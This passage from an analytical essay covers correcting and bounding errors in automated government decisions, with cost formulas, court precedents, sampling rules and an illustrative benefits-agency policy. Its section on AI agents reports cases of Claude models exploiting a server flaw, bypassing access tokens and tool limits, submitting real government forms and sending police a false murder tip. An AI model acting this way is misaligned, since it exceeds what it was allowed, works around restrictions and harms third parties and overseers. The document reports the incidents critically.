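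Any definition of the class will also exclude some people who may deserve relief. The Act does not cover convictions if the appeal court had already dismissed an appeal or refused permission for one. This left out at least 19 people who had tried to appeal, while the Act cleared others who had not. The exclusion is defensible where judges had looked into Horizon and found that the conviction did not depend on it, but it is harsher on anyone who lost before the bugs were public. The Act also covers only cases brought by certain prosecutors. In July 2026 the government department responsible for benefits was still reviewing about 100 of its own prosecutions of postmasters, as reported in Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

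Another option is to leave decisions in force while the agency repairs them, which American lawyers call remand without vacatur. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), about fees that the commission charged a uranium processor. A federal appeal court in Washington found that the commission had not properly explained why it gave universities a break but not companies in Allied-Signal's position. It left the fees in place and sent the matter back, after weighing two factors:

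1. How serious is the defect, and so how doubtful is it that the agency chose correctly?
2. How much disruption would it cause to cancel the decision now, if the agency may later restore it?

The commission could probably fix its explanation, and cancelling the fees might have forced it to refund money that it could not collect again.

Both factors would have favored cancelling the MiDAS findings. Most were wrong, and the state could have stopped collecting money without disrupting much. The answer might be different for a benefits system that wrongly refused some eligible people and approved some ineligible ones. If a court cancelled every decision, people who had correctly received benefits could lose them while they waited for a new decision. Critics also worry that an agency has little reason to hurry once a court has left its decisions in force, so a judge who leaves them in force should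 set a deadline.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, applies these remedies to AI. He warns that cancelling every decision a system made could affect millions of people the flaw never touched and overwhelm the agency that has to redo them. Leaving the decisions in force may then be better, and may be enough if the flaw is only procedural. But he accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the system "systematically denied benefits to eligible claimants". Courts could also order the agency to fix a specific failure, or to submit to outside audits if the problems are deeper.

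Under the larger proposal that includes these remedies, agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each important AI system, with its data, test results, known weaknesses and a log of every change. They would have to give public notice and an explanation of any update that substantially changed who gets approved. If an agency had followed a defined audit process, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw.

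The change log would help with the overlooked letters by showing which claims the faulty version had handled. The presumption is riskier. Robodebt's software calculated averages correctly, and an audit that only checked whether it worked as designed would have passed it. The fault was using averages when the law required actual fortnightly income. An audit would have caught this only by comparing a sample of the debts with people's payslips. Caputo acknowledges a different risk, that his proposal fails if auditing costs grow as fast as the systems' complexity.

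### The cost of rechecking and of voiding

Caputo does not say how many decisions must be wrong before a court should cancel them all. A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an agency has used faulty software to demand repayment from 40,000 people, with an average debt of $2,000. Let

- *s* be the share of the demands that are wrong
- *c* be the cost of rechecking one case, here $300
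- *h* be the harm that a wrongly accused person suffers while she waits for the recheck
- *d* be the loss when the agency forgives a debt that someone really owed, here $2,000.

Rechecking everything costs *c* + *sh* per case, and voiding everything costs (1 − *s*)*d*. Voiding is therefore cheaper when

*s* > (*d* − *c*) / (*d* + *h*).

If waiting does $1,000 of harm, voiding is cheaper once more than 57 percent of the demands are wrong. If waiting does $10,000 of harm, because people lose their homes or jobs, the threshold falls to 14 percent. The table gives total costs in millions of dollars and leaves out refunds to people who owed nothing, since the agency has to pay those either way.

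| Share wrong | Recheck all, $1,000 harm | Recheck all, $10,000 harm | Void all | Suspend all, then recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 52 | 72 | 12 |
| 50% | 32 | 212 | 40 | 12 |
| 85% | 46 | 352 | 12 | 12 |

The last column assumes that the agency stops collecting from everyone until it has checked their cases, and that this prevents the harm of waiting. Suspension is then the cheapest choice unless at least 85 percent of the demands are wrong, which is also Michigan's error rate. In practice, suspension would cost a little more because some people who owe money would become harder to collect from.

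An agency can suspend a debt with one instruction, but not the effects of a criminal record or a completed deportation. The harm of waiting therefore stays high for those decisions, which favors voiding them. But there is no obvious way to measure the harm of clearing someone who really did steal, so the formula cannot settle a case like Horizon. It can only show how much weight the government must have put on the innocent postmasters.

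The calculation also assumes that rechecks are accurate. If half of the 40,000 demands are wrong and lost records lead reviewers to uphold a fifth of those, 4,000 people will still face demands for money they do not owe.

Deciding how much compensation people should get is a separate cost, and applying one rule to everyone can also be much cheaper here than assessing each person individually. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) covers two compensation schemes for people with quashed convictions. The scheme for 111 people cleared by the courts cost £17.6 million in administrative legal fees, or about £160,000 each. The scheme for people cleared by statute cost £1.7 million, or roughly £3,400 per settled claim.

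Most of that gap probably comes from how the schemes paid people rather than how their convictions ended. The later scheme offered a fixed £600,000 from the start, while the earlier one spent two years assessing losses individually before offering the same amount. In the largest scheme, for postmasters without convictions, a fixed offer of £75,000 overpaid some claimants. But the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, said in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* that the scheme "would have been overwhelmed" without it.

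An agency that discovers a fault can quickly estimate what share of its decisions are wrong by rechecking a random sample. Rechecking 400 of the 40,000 cases would cost $120,000 and give an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The agency could suspend collection from everyone on the first day, then choose between rechecking the remaining cases and voiding the decisions when the sample is done.

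## Setting an error limit for decisions that cannot be undone

Before an agency does something it cannot undo, it needs to know how sure it must be and to have a way to check whether its decisions are as accurate as it thinks.

### How sure to be before acting

Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let

- *p* be the probability that acting is right
- *C*₁ be the cost of acting wrongly
- *C*₂ be the cost of wrongly failing to act.

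Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

*p* ≥ *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure. Blackstone was stating a principle, and courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but the calculation shows how quickly the required certainty rises as wrongful action gets worse.

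| How many times worse it is to act wrongly | Minimum probability of being right | Most wrong actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 91 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that every case only just reaches the threshold. Most will exceed it, so the actual error rate should be lower.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible, so an irreversible act does not always require near-certainty. If a patient would take a month to recover from an unnecessary emergency operation, and failing to operate on someone who needs it is 20 times as bad, the surgeon should operate whenever the chance that the patient needs the operation is above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

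The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and AI systems can be confidently wrong, as they were in the test on Indian contract law. An agency that wants to act at 99 percent confidence has to check that decisions with that score are right 99 percent of the time.

### Harms that people refuse to price

Many people object to treating an innocent person's death as a cost to set against other costs. If *C*₁ is infinite, the threshold is 100 percent, which no institution that relies on evidence can reach. Some opponents of the death penalty accept this and conclude that the state should never execute anyone. Their argument is strong because a prison sentence also protects the public, and a court can at least cut it short. The surgeon has no such alternative. If both a wrong operation and a wrong refusal can kill, treating both costs as infinite gives no threshold.

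Another objection is that a total of the harms doesn't show who suffers them. A wrongly deported man bears nearly all of *C*₁, while the benefits of quick deportations are spread over everyone else. This is a good reason to guarantee some protections regardless of the total, such as a hearing and a decision by an authorized person, and to use the threshold only for what remains.

Any agency that deports people already accepts some risk of error, and refusing to set a numerical limit only leaves that risk unstated. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) make a similar complaint about official guidance on AI, which calls for accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them. The European Union's 144-page AI Act requires accuracy but, they point out, sets no minimum.

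The main example is a court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. One is fairly accurate overall but more often exaggerates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second treats the groups equally but makes slightly more errors about everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as neutral as the second, but needs much more private data. The court cannot make this choice just by setting a limit on the total error rate.

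Bambauer and Zarsky argue that if the law sets no priorities, a system whose developer has weighed these values carefully should count as fair enough. That is reasonable for a company facing vague rules, but when the result is jail or deportation, a legislature or public agency should weigh them publicly rather than leave that to a vendor.

Some errors need not be tolerated, because fixing them may not make anything else worse. One medical tool used patients' past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the data had more often declined treatment, partly for financial reasons, so the tool rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Once someone finds a fault like this, it should be fixed even if the tool's errors are within the limit.

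### Moving the check to before the act

Suppose a wrong decision does harm *H*, and a later correction would undo a share *r* of it. Catching the error beforehand, rather than correcting it later, prevents *H*(1 − *r*) of harm. This may be almost nothing for an underpaid pension, but it is all of *H* for an execution. An institution should therefore spend more on checks before it acts when a later correction would undo less of the harm.

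American law has several ways of limiting errors in decisions that cannot be undone. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop a person's welfare payments until it had offered a hearing. The city already offered a hearing afterwards, with back pay for those who won. The Court thought this was too late, because someone with no other income might have nothing to live on while waiting.

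Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend the same protection to disability benefits. It told judges to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, that doctors' written reports are fairly reliable evidence, and that anyone who later wins gets full back pay. But George Eldridge appears to have lost more than the payments. According to Justice William Brennan's dissent, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after they stopped.

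The Court's view of reliability may need revising if the official now reads an AI summary of the doctors' reports instead of the reports themselves. The justices also struggled with error statistics. The reversal rate was 58.6 percent of appealed decisions but 3.3 percent of all decisions.

A court can also order a stay, which puts a decision on hold during an appeal. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian, wanted to remain in the United States while he challenged his deportation. The Supreme Court told judges to consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the person would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would hurt others, and where the public interest lies.

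The Court added that deportation is not automatically irreparable, because people who win their cases can come back. It relied on the government's assurance that the government helped them return. In 2012 the government admitted that its process for this may have been less consistently effective than its brief had implied. An institution that treats a decision as reversible should therefore measure how often it actually reverses such decisions and how much the people affected get back.

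Most U.S. states with the death penalty require an appeal court to review every death sentence, whether or not the prisoner asks. The Supreme Court pointed to this safeguard when it upheld Georgia's death penalty law in 1976. Automatic review solves the problem of wronged people who don't appeal, but the estimate that about 4 percent of people sentenced to death are innocent shows that reviewers can still miss errors.

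### When a delay is worth its cost

The *Mathews* factors can be turned into a rough calculation. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches a wrong one, *L* the loss avoided by catching it before it takes effect, and *k* the average cost of the delay and the check. Out of *N* decisions, *Ne* are wrong and the check catches *Ned* of them, saving *NedL* in total. The delay costs *Nk*. Dividing both by *N* shows that delay pays when

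*edL* > *k*.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand applied the same reasoning to negligence. In his view, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

Say an agency is about to stop payments of $1,000 a month, and 5 percent of these decisions are wrong. A person wrongly cut off suffers $10,000 of harm that back pay cannot repair, such as an eviction. If the agency waits a month and checks every case, it catches 80 percent of the errors and saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 per decision. But it also pays an extra $1,000 to each of the 95 percent who are not entitled to it, or $950 per decision if it can't recover the money. Even before the cost of the check, the delay seems not to be worth it. (An economist might count less than the full $950, because the recipients benefit from the money.)

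Delay becomes clearly worthwhile if the agency waits only for people who object. In the earlier example of an agency with 100,000 decisions, 24 percent of the appeals were against wrong decisions. At that rate, a delay saves 0.24 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $1,920 per objection, and it costs $760 in payments to people who aren't entitled and perhaps $300 for the review. *Goldberg* requires roughly this arrangement, since the hearing is for people who ask for one.

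It does not help the 88 percent of wronged people in that example who never object. A cheaper check, such as a $20 phone call before the payments stop, could still help them. If the call caught just one error in ten, it would save 0.05 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $50 per decision.

In an emergency, even a short delay can do harm. Suppose an AI system's recommendations for immediate surgery are wrong 5 percent of the time, and needless surgery shortens a patient's life by one year on average. Waiting an hour for a specialist catches half of the errors and saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 years per patient. If the wait shortens the average patient's life by 0.1 years, the hospital should not wait. A ten-minute check by another doctor might catch 40 percent of the errors, which would save 0.02 years per patient. If that delay shortens the average patient's life by only 0.01 years, the check is worth doing.

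Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability of being right is above the threshold. Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it irreversibly. Developing the area now removes the chance to use better information that may arrive later.

Suppose a surgeon is 70 percent sure that a patient needs a leg amputated. If he is right, the operation does 100 units of good, and if he is wrong, it does 150 units of harm. If he must decide today, he should operate, because his confidence is above the threshold of 150/250, or 60 percent, and the expected benefit is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 units. But if a test tomorrow will settle the question, he can wait and operate only if the test confirms the need, for an expected benefit of 0.7 × 100 = 70 units. Waiting is better unless the delay does more than 45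 units of harm. If he could reattach the leg without any harm, he would lose nothing by operating today.

Waiting has this value only if someone obtains the new information and is willing to act on it. Bank records that might have cleared Angela Lipps already existed when a judge signed the warrant, so waiting would have helped her only if someone had asked for them.

### What counts as accurate enough

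After choosing its safeguards, an institution still needs a benchmark for the errors they miss. An obvious candidate is the error rate of the people who did the job before. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues for borrowing the law's usual test for human conduct, which compares it with what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances.

Diamantis (2025) thinks in *Reasonable AI* that this sets the bar too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. In the experiment on car accident law, for example, an AI model could have chosen the wrong state's law in a quarter of cases and still done better than the federal judges. But comparing an AI system only with other AI systems is often impossible, because there may be too few to establish a norm.

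Diamantis proposes comparing the rate at which a company's AI system causes injuries with the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. The company would be negligent if its system's rate were higher. Suppose people decide 90 percent of benefit claims and get 6 percent wrong, while AI systems decide the rest and get 2 percent wrong. The combined error rate is 5.6 percent, so a new system with a 4 percent error rate would pass. Once AI systems decide 80 percent of claims, the combined rate falls to 2.8 percent and the same system would fail.

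One advantage of this standard is that it rises as AI improves. But if an agency's system is the only AI doing the job, the combined test is no stricter than a comparison with people. The overall average includes the system's own decisions, so the system can be worse than that average only if it is also worse than the average of the people doing the job. The first AI system in a field would therefore have to meet only the low human standard that Diamantis objects to.

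A bruise and a death also count the same in an injury total unless someone measures them separately. An agency could match the combined rate exactly and still be careless if it skipped a $20 phone call that would have prevented an irreversible decision, so the average is a weak defense in such a case.

A fixed limit is the other option. According to a Lawfare discussion of AI liability, juries normally decide what counts as reasonable care, but a legislature or agency can define some violations in advance, as traffic laws do. Breaking such a rule is enough to prove unreasonable conduct. A fixed limit is easy to understand and hard to dispute after an accident, but it goes out of date. A 5 percent error limit might be strict when an agency adopts it and far too lenient three years later, so a fixed limit should have an expiry date.

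One sensible approach is to apply the fixed limit or the combined rate, whichever is stricter. The combined rate alone may be enough for decisions that are easy to undo.

### Errors in a draft and errors in a decision

A limit also has to specify which errors count. In his 2024 essay on legal practice, Aidid argues that lawyers who use probabilistic tools have to tolerate more error. People expect a space bar to work every time and notice immediately when it doesn't. A tool that drafts a brief can produce something excellent, mediocre or partly invented, and some error is inevitable because the task is open-ended.

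Aidid limits this tolerance to what he calls processual errors, which happen while someone is completing a task, as opposed to ultimate errors, which reach the client or the court. If an AI tool drafts a contract clause that gives a party the wrong rights, the error is processual and ethically no worse than a mistake in an early human draft. It becomes an ultimate error when the lawyer passes the clause on. In the first well-known case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ChatGPT invented court cases and two New York lawyers filed them without checking. According to Aidid, the lawyers' ethical violation was failing to correct the error.

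For irreversible decisions, an agency could accept a fairly high error rate in AI drafts if its checks are good, and apply a strict limit to the decisions that take effect. It should still record mistakes in the drafts, because a rise means the checks have more errors to catch.

Checking is the difficult part. Aidid compares the AI tool to a junior lawyer who writes a research memo. The senior lawyer can't fully judge the memo without reading the sources herself, so she relies on other grounds for trust, such as having worked with the junior before or knowing that the firm hires carefully. An AI tool has no comparable work history, and a new version may behave differently from the one she learned to trust, so her trust has to rest on test results instead.

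### How many clean cases prove a limit

Testing for rare errors takes a surprisingly large number of cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After *n* cases without an error, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This approximation holds when *p* is small.

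| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A hospital that has used an AI tool on 200 patients without a mistake can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.5 percent. That is little reassurance if a mistake would kill someone. Some fields have too few cases for a better test. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for death sentences would take about 3,000 sentences without an error, or 40 percent of the number American courts imposed from 1973 to 2004.

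The cases also have to be independent. GPT-5's 200 correct runs in the car accident experiment were repeated answers to a few versions of one dispute, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy on other questions. Three thousand files from one office have a similar weakness if the same staff prepared them all.

A clean record may also contain errors that the checkers missed. If the checkers catch only 80 percent of errors, the limit becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,750 cases instead of 3,000. A major update to the model restarts the count, unless the agency can show that the update did not affect the task.

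Good systems can also fail this test. A model that errs once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. The agency can use a larger sample and allow a few mistakes. It can also run the system alongside its staff for a year without acting on the system's answers. That produces thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk, though someone still has to find out which answers were right.

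If there will never be enough cases to prove that the AI meets the error limit, the institution should not claim that it does. It can still use the AI to search for missing evidence or suggest objections, as long as a person makes the decision without relying on the AI's conclusion.

### AI agents that act directly

Aidid's distinction between draft errors and final errors assumes that a person reviews the draft before it becomes final. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can act without that review. If an agent deletes a file or sends a message this way, any error in its draft is also a final error.

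AI developers already have rules about actions that are hard to undo. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said the agent would request permission before consequential actions such as purchases. In its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks for special caution with destructive actions. It suggests that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the time just before such an action.

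Such rules do not always work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing tokens or fees that protected data, and using link shorteners to escape a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

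In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

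The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after its July 18 date, and told the police on October 7. No investigator saw the tip because the police website had marked it as spam, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip did no harm because of a police spam filter. Anthropic's own safeguards did not stop it or detect it for more than two months, by which time detectives could have questioned an innocent person. An error limit for agents should count actions like this one in full, since the same action could have done real damage on a site with a weaker filter.

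Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before the last step. These may be the visa forms that Stan mentions in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). Anthropic considers the cases it has found significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. The police tip doesn't fit this explanation well, since nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content.

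The company has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. According to Bot Mutiny, it has also built tools that blocked all of the described cases when it tried them. That is encouraging, but blocking a few known cases is very weak evidence that the tools would block an unfamiliar one.

The instructions in the police test listed what the model must not do, but nobody had thought to include tip forms. Listing what an agent may do is safer, because an action that nobody anticipated stays off limits until someone adds it. The environment can also enforce the list. For example, if the test program cannot submit forms, safety does not depend on the model's judgment about which forms are harmless.

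For everything else, the rule for delays also applies to confirmations. Suppose an agent's actions are wrong once in 1,000 times, the person who approves them catches half of the errors, and each approval takes 50 cents of her time. Asking is worth the cost when 0.001 × 0.5 × *L* > $0.50, which means the irreversible loss *L* must be above $1,000. But people who approve hundreds of routine requests a day will probably stop reading them. If she then catches only one error in 20, the loss must be above $10,000. An agent should therefore ask rarely, and mainly about actions that nobody can undo.

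### An illustrative policy for a benefits agency

The following policy is an illustration with invented numbers. No agency uses it, and another agency could reasonably choose different limits.

The agency uses AI to recommend when to stop disability payments, and stops about 20,000 a year. It estimates that wrongly stopping a payment does $10,000 of harm and wrongly continuing one costs $1,000 before the next review. This ten-to-one ratio gives the same threshold as Blackstone's, so the system may recommend stopping a payment only if the claimant is at least 91 percent likely to be ineligible.

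Before any payment stops, the claimant gets a phone call and a letter with the reasons and the AI's summary of her file. She has two weeks to object. If she does, the payments continue until an official who has not seen the AI's recommendation reads the original documents and decides.

When the agency discovers an error, it puts it in one of three classes.

| Class | Examples | What the agency does | Limit | Check |
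|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated | Wrong page number; misspelled employer | Fixes the text and records the error; the decision stands | 5% of letters | 208 random letters a quarter, with at most 5 errors |
| Corrected | False job in the summary; missed doctor's letter | Restores payments the same day, then decides again | 1% of stopped payments | 628 random cases a year, reread from the original documents, with at most 2 wrong |
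| Voiding | Official never opened the file; system dropped the claimant's whole reply | Cancels the decision, whatever the evidence, and assigns a new official | None accepted | Automatic comparison of the logs for every case |

The agency may tolerate a factual error only if it can show, by rerunning the model if necessary, that the chance the error changed the result is below 5 percent. If the records needed for that test are missing, the agency corrects the error. Before deciding, it also checks other files for the same error. If 500 cases each had a 2 percent chance of a changed result, about ten people would be wrongly cut off, so the agency would correct the error in all 500.

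The 1 percent limit is stricter than both benchmarks in this example. The agency's staff used to wrongly stop 3 percent of payments, and the combined error rate for people and AI at similar agencies is 2 percent. The sample sizes follow the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule but allow for a few errors. If at most 2 of the 628 cases are wrong, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent. At $300 a case, the check costs about $188,000 a year.

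If the sample contains three or more errors, the agency has failed to show that the system meets the limit, though it hasn't proved that the system exceeds it. When a decision can leave someone homeless, that failure should be enough to suspend the AI's recommendations until the agency has found the cause. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.3 percent would fail this test about three times in ten, so the agency needs enough staff to work without it for a while.

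One sample cannot show that the limit holds for each group of claimants. If the agency wants the same assurance for five groups, such as people with mental illness or people who need an interpreter, it must check 628 cases from each, at a total cost of about $942,000. It may decide to do this only for the groups most likely to be harmed by the system's errors, but it should say which groups it left out.

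Even if the agency meets its limit, up to 200 people a year could wrongly lose their payments. The agency should publish that number as well as the percentage, and keep enough money and staff to find those people and restore their payments.
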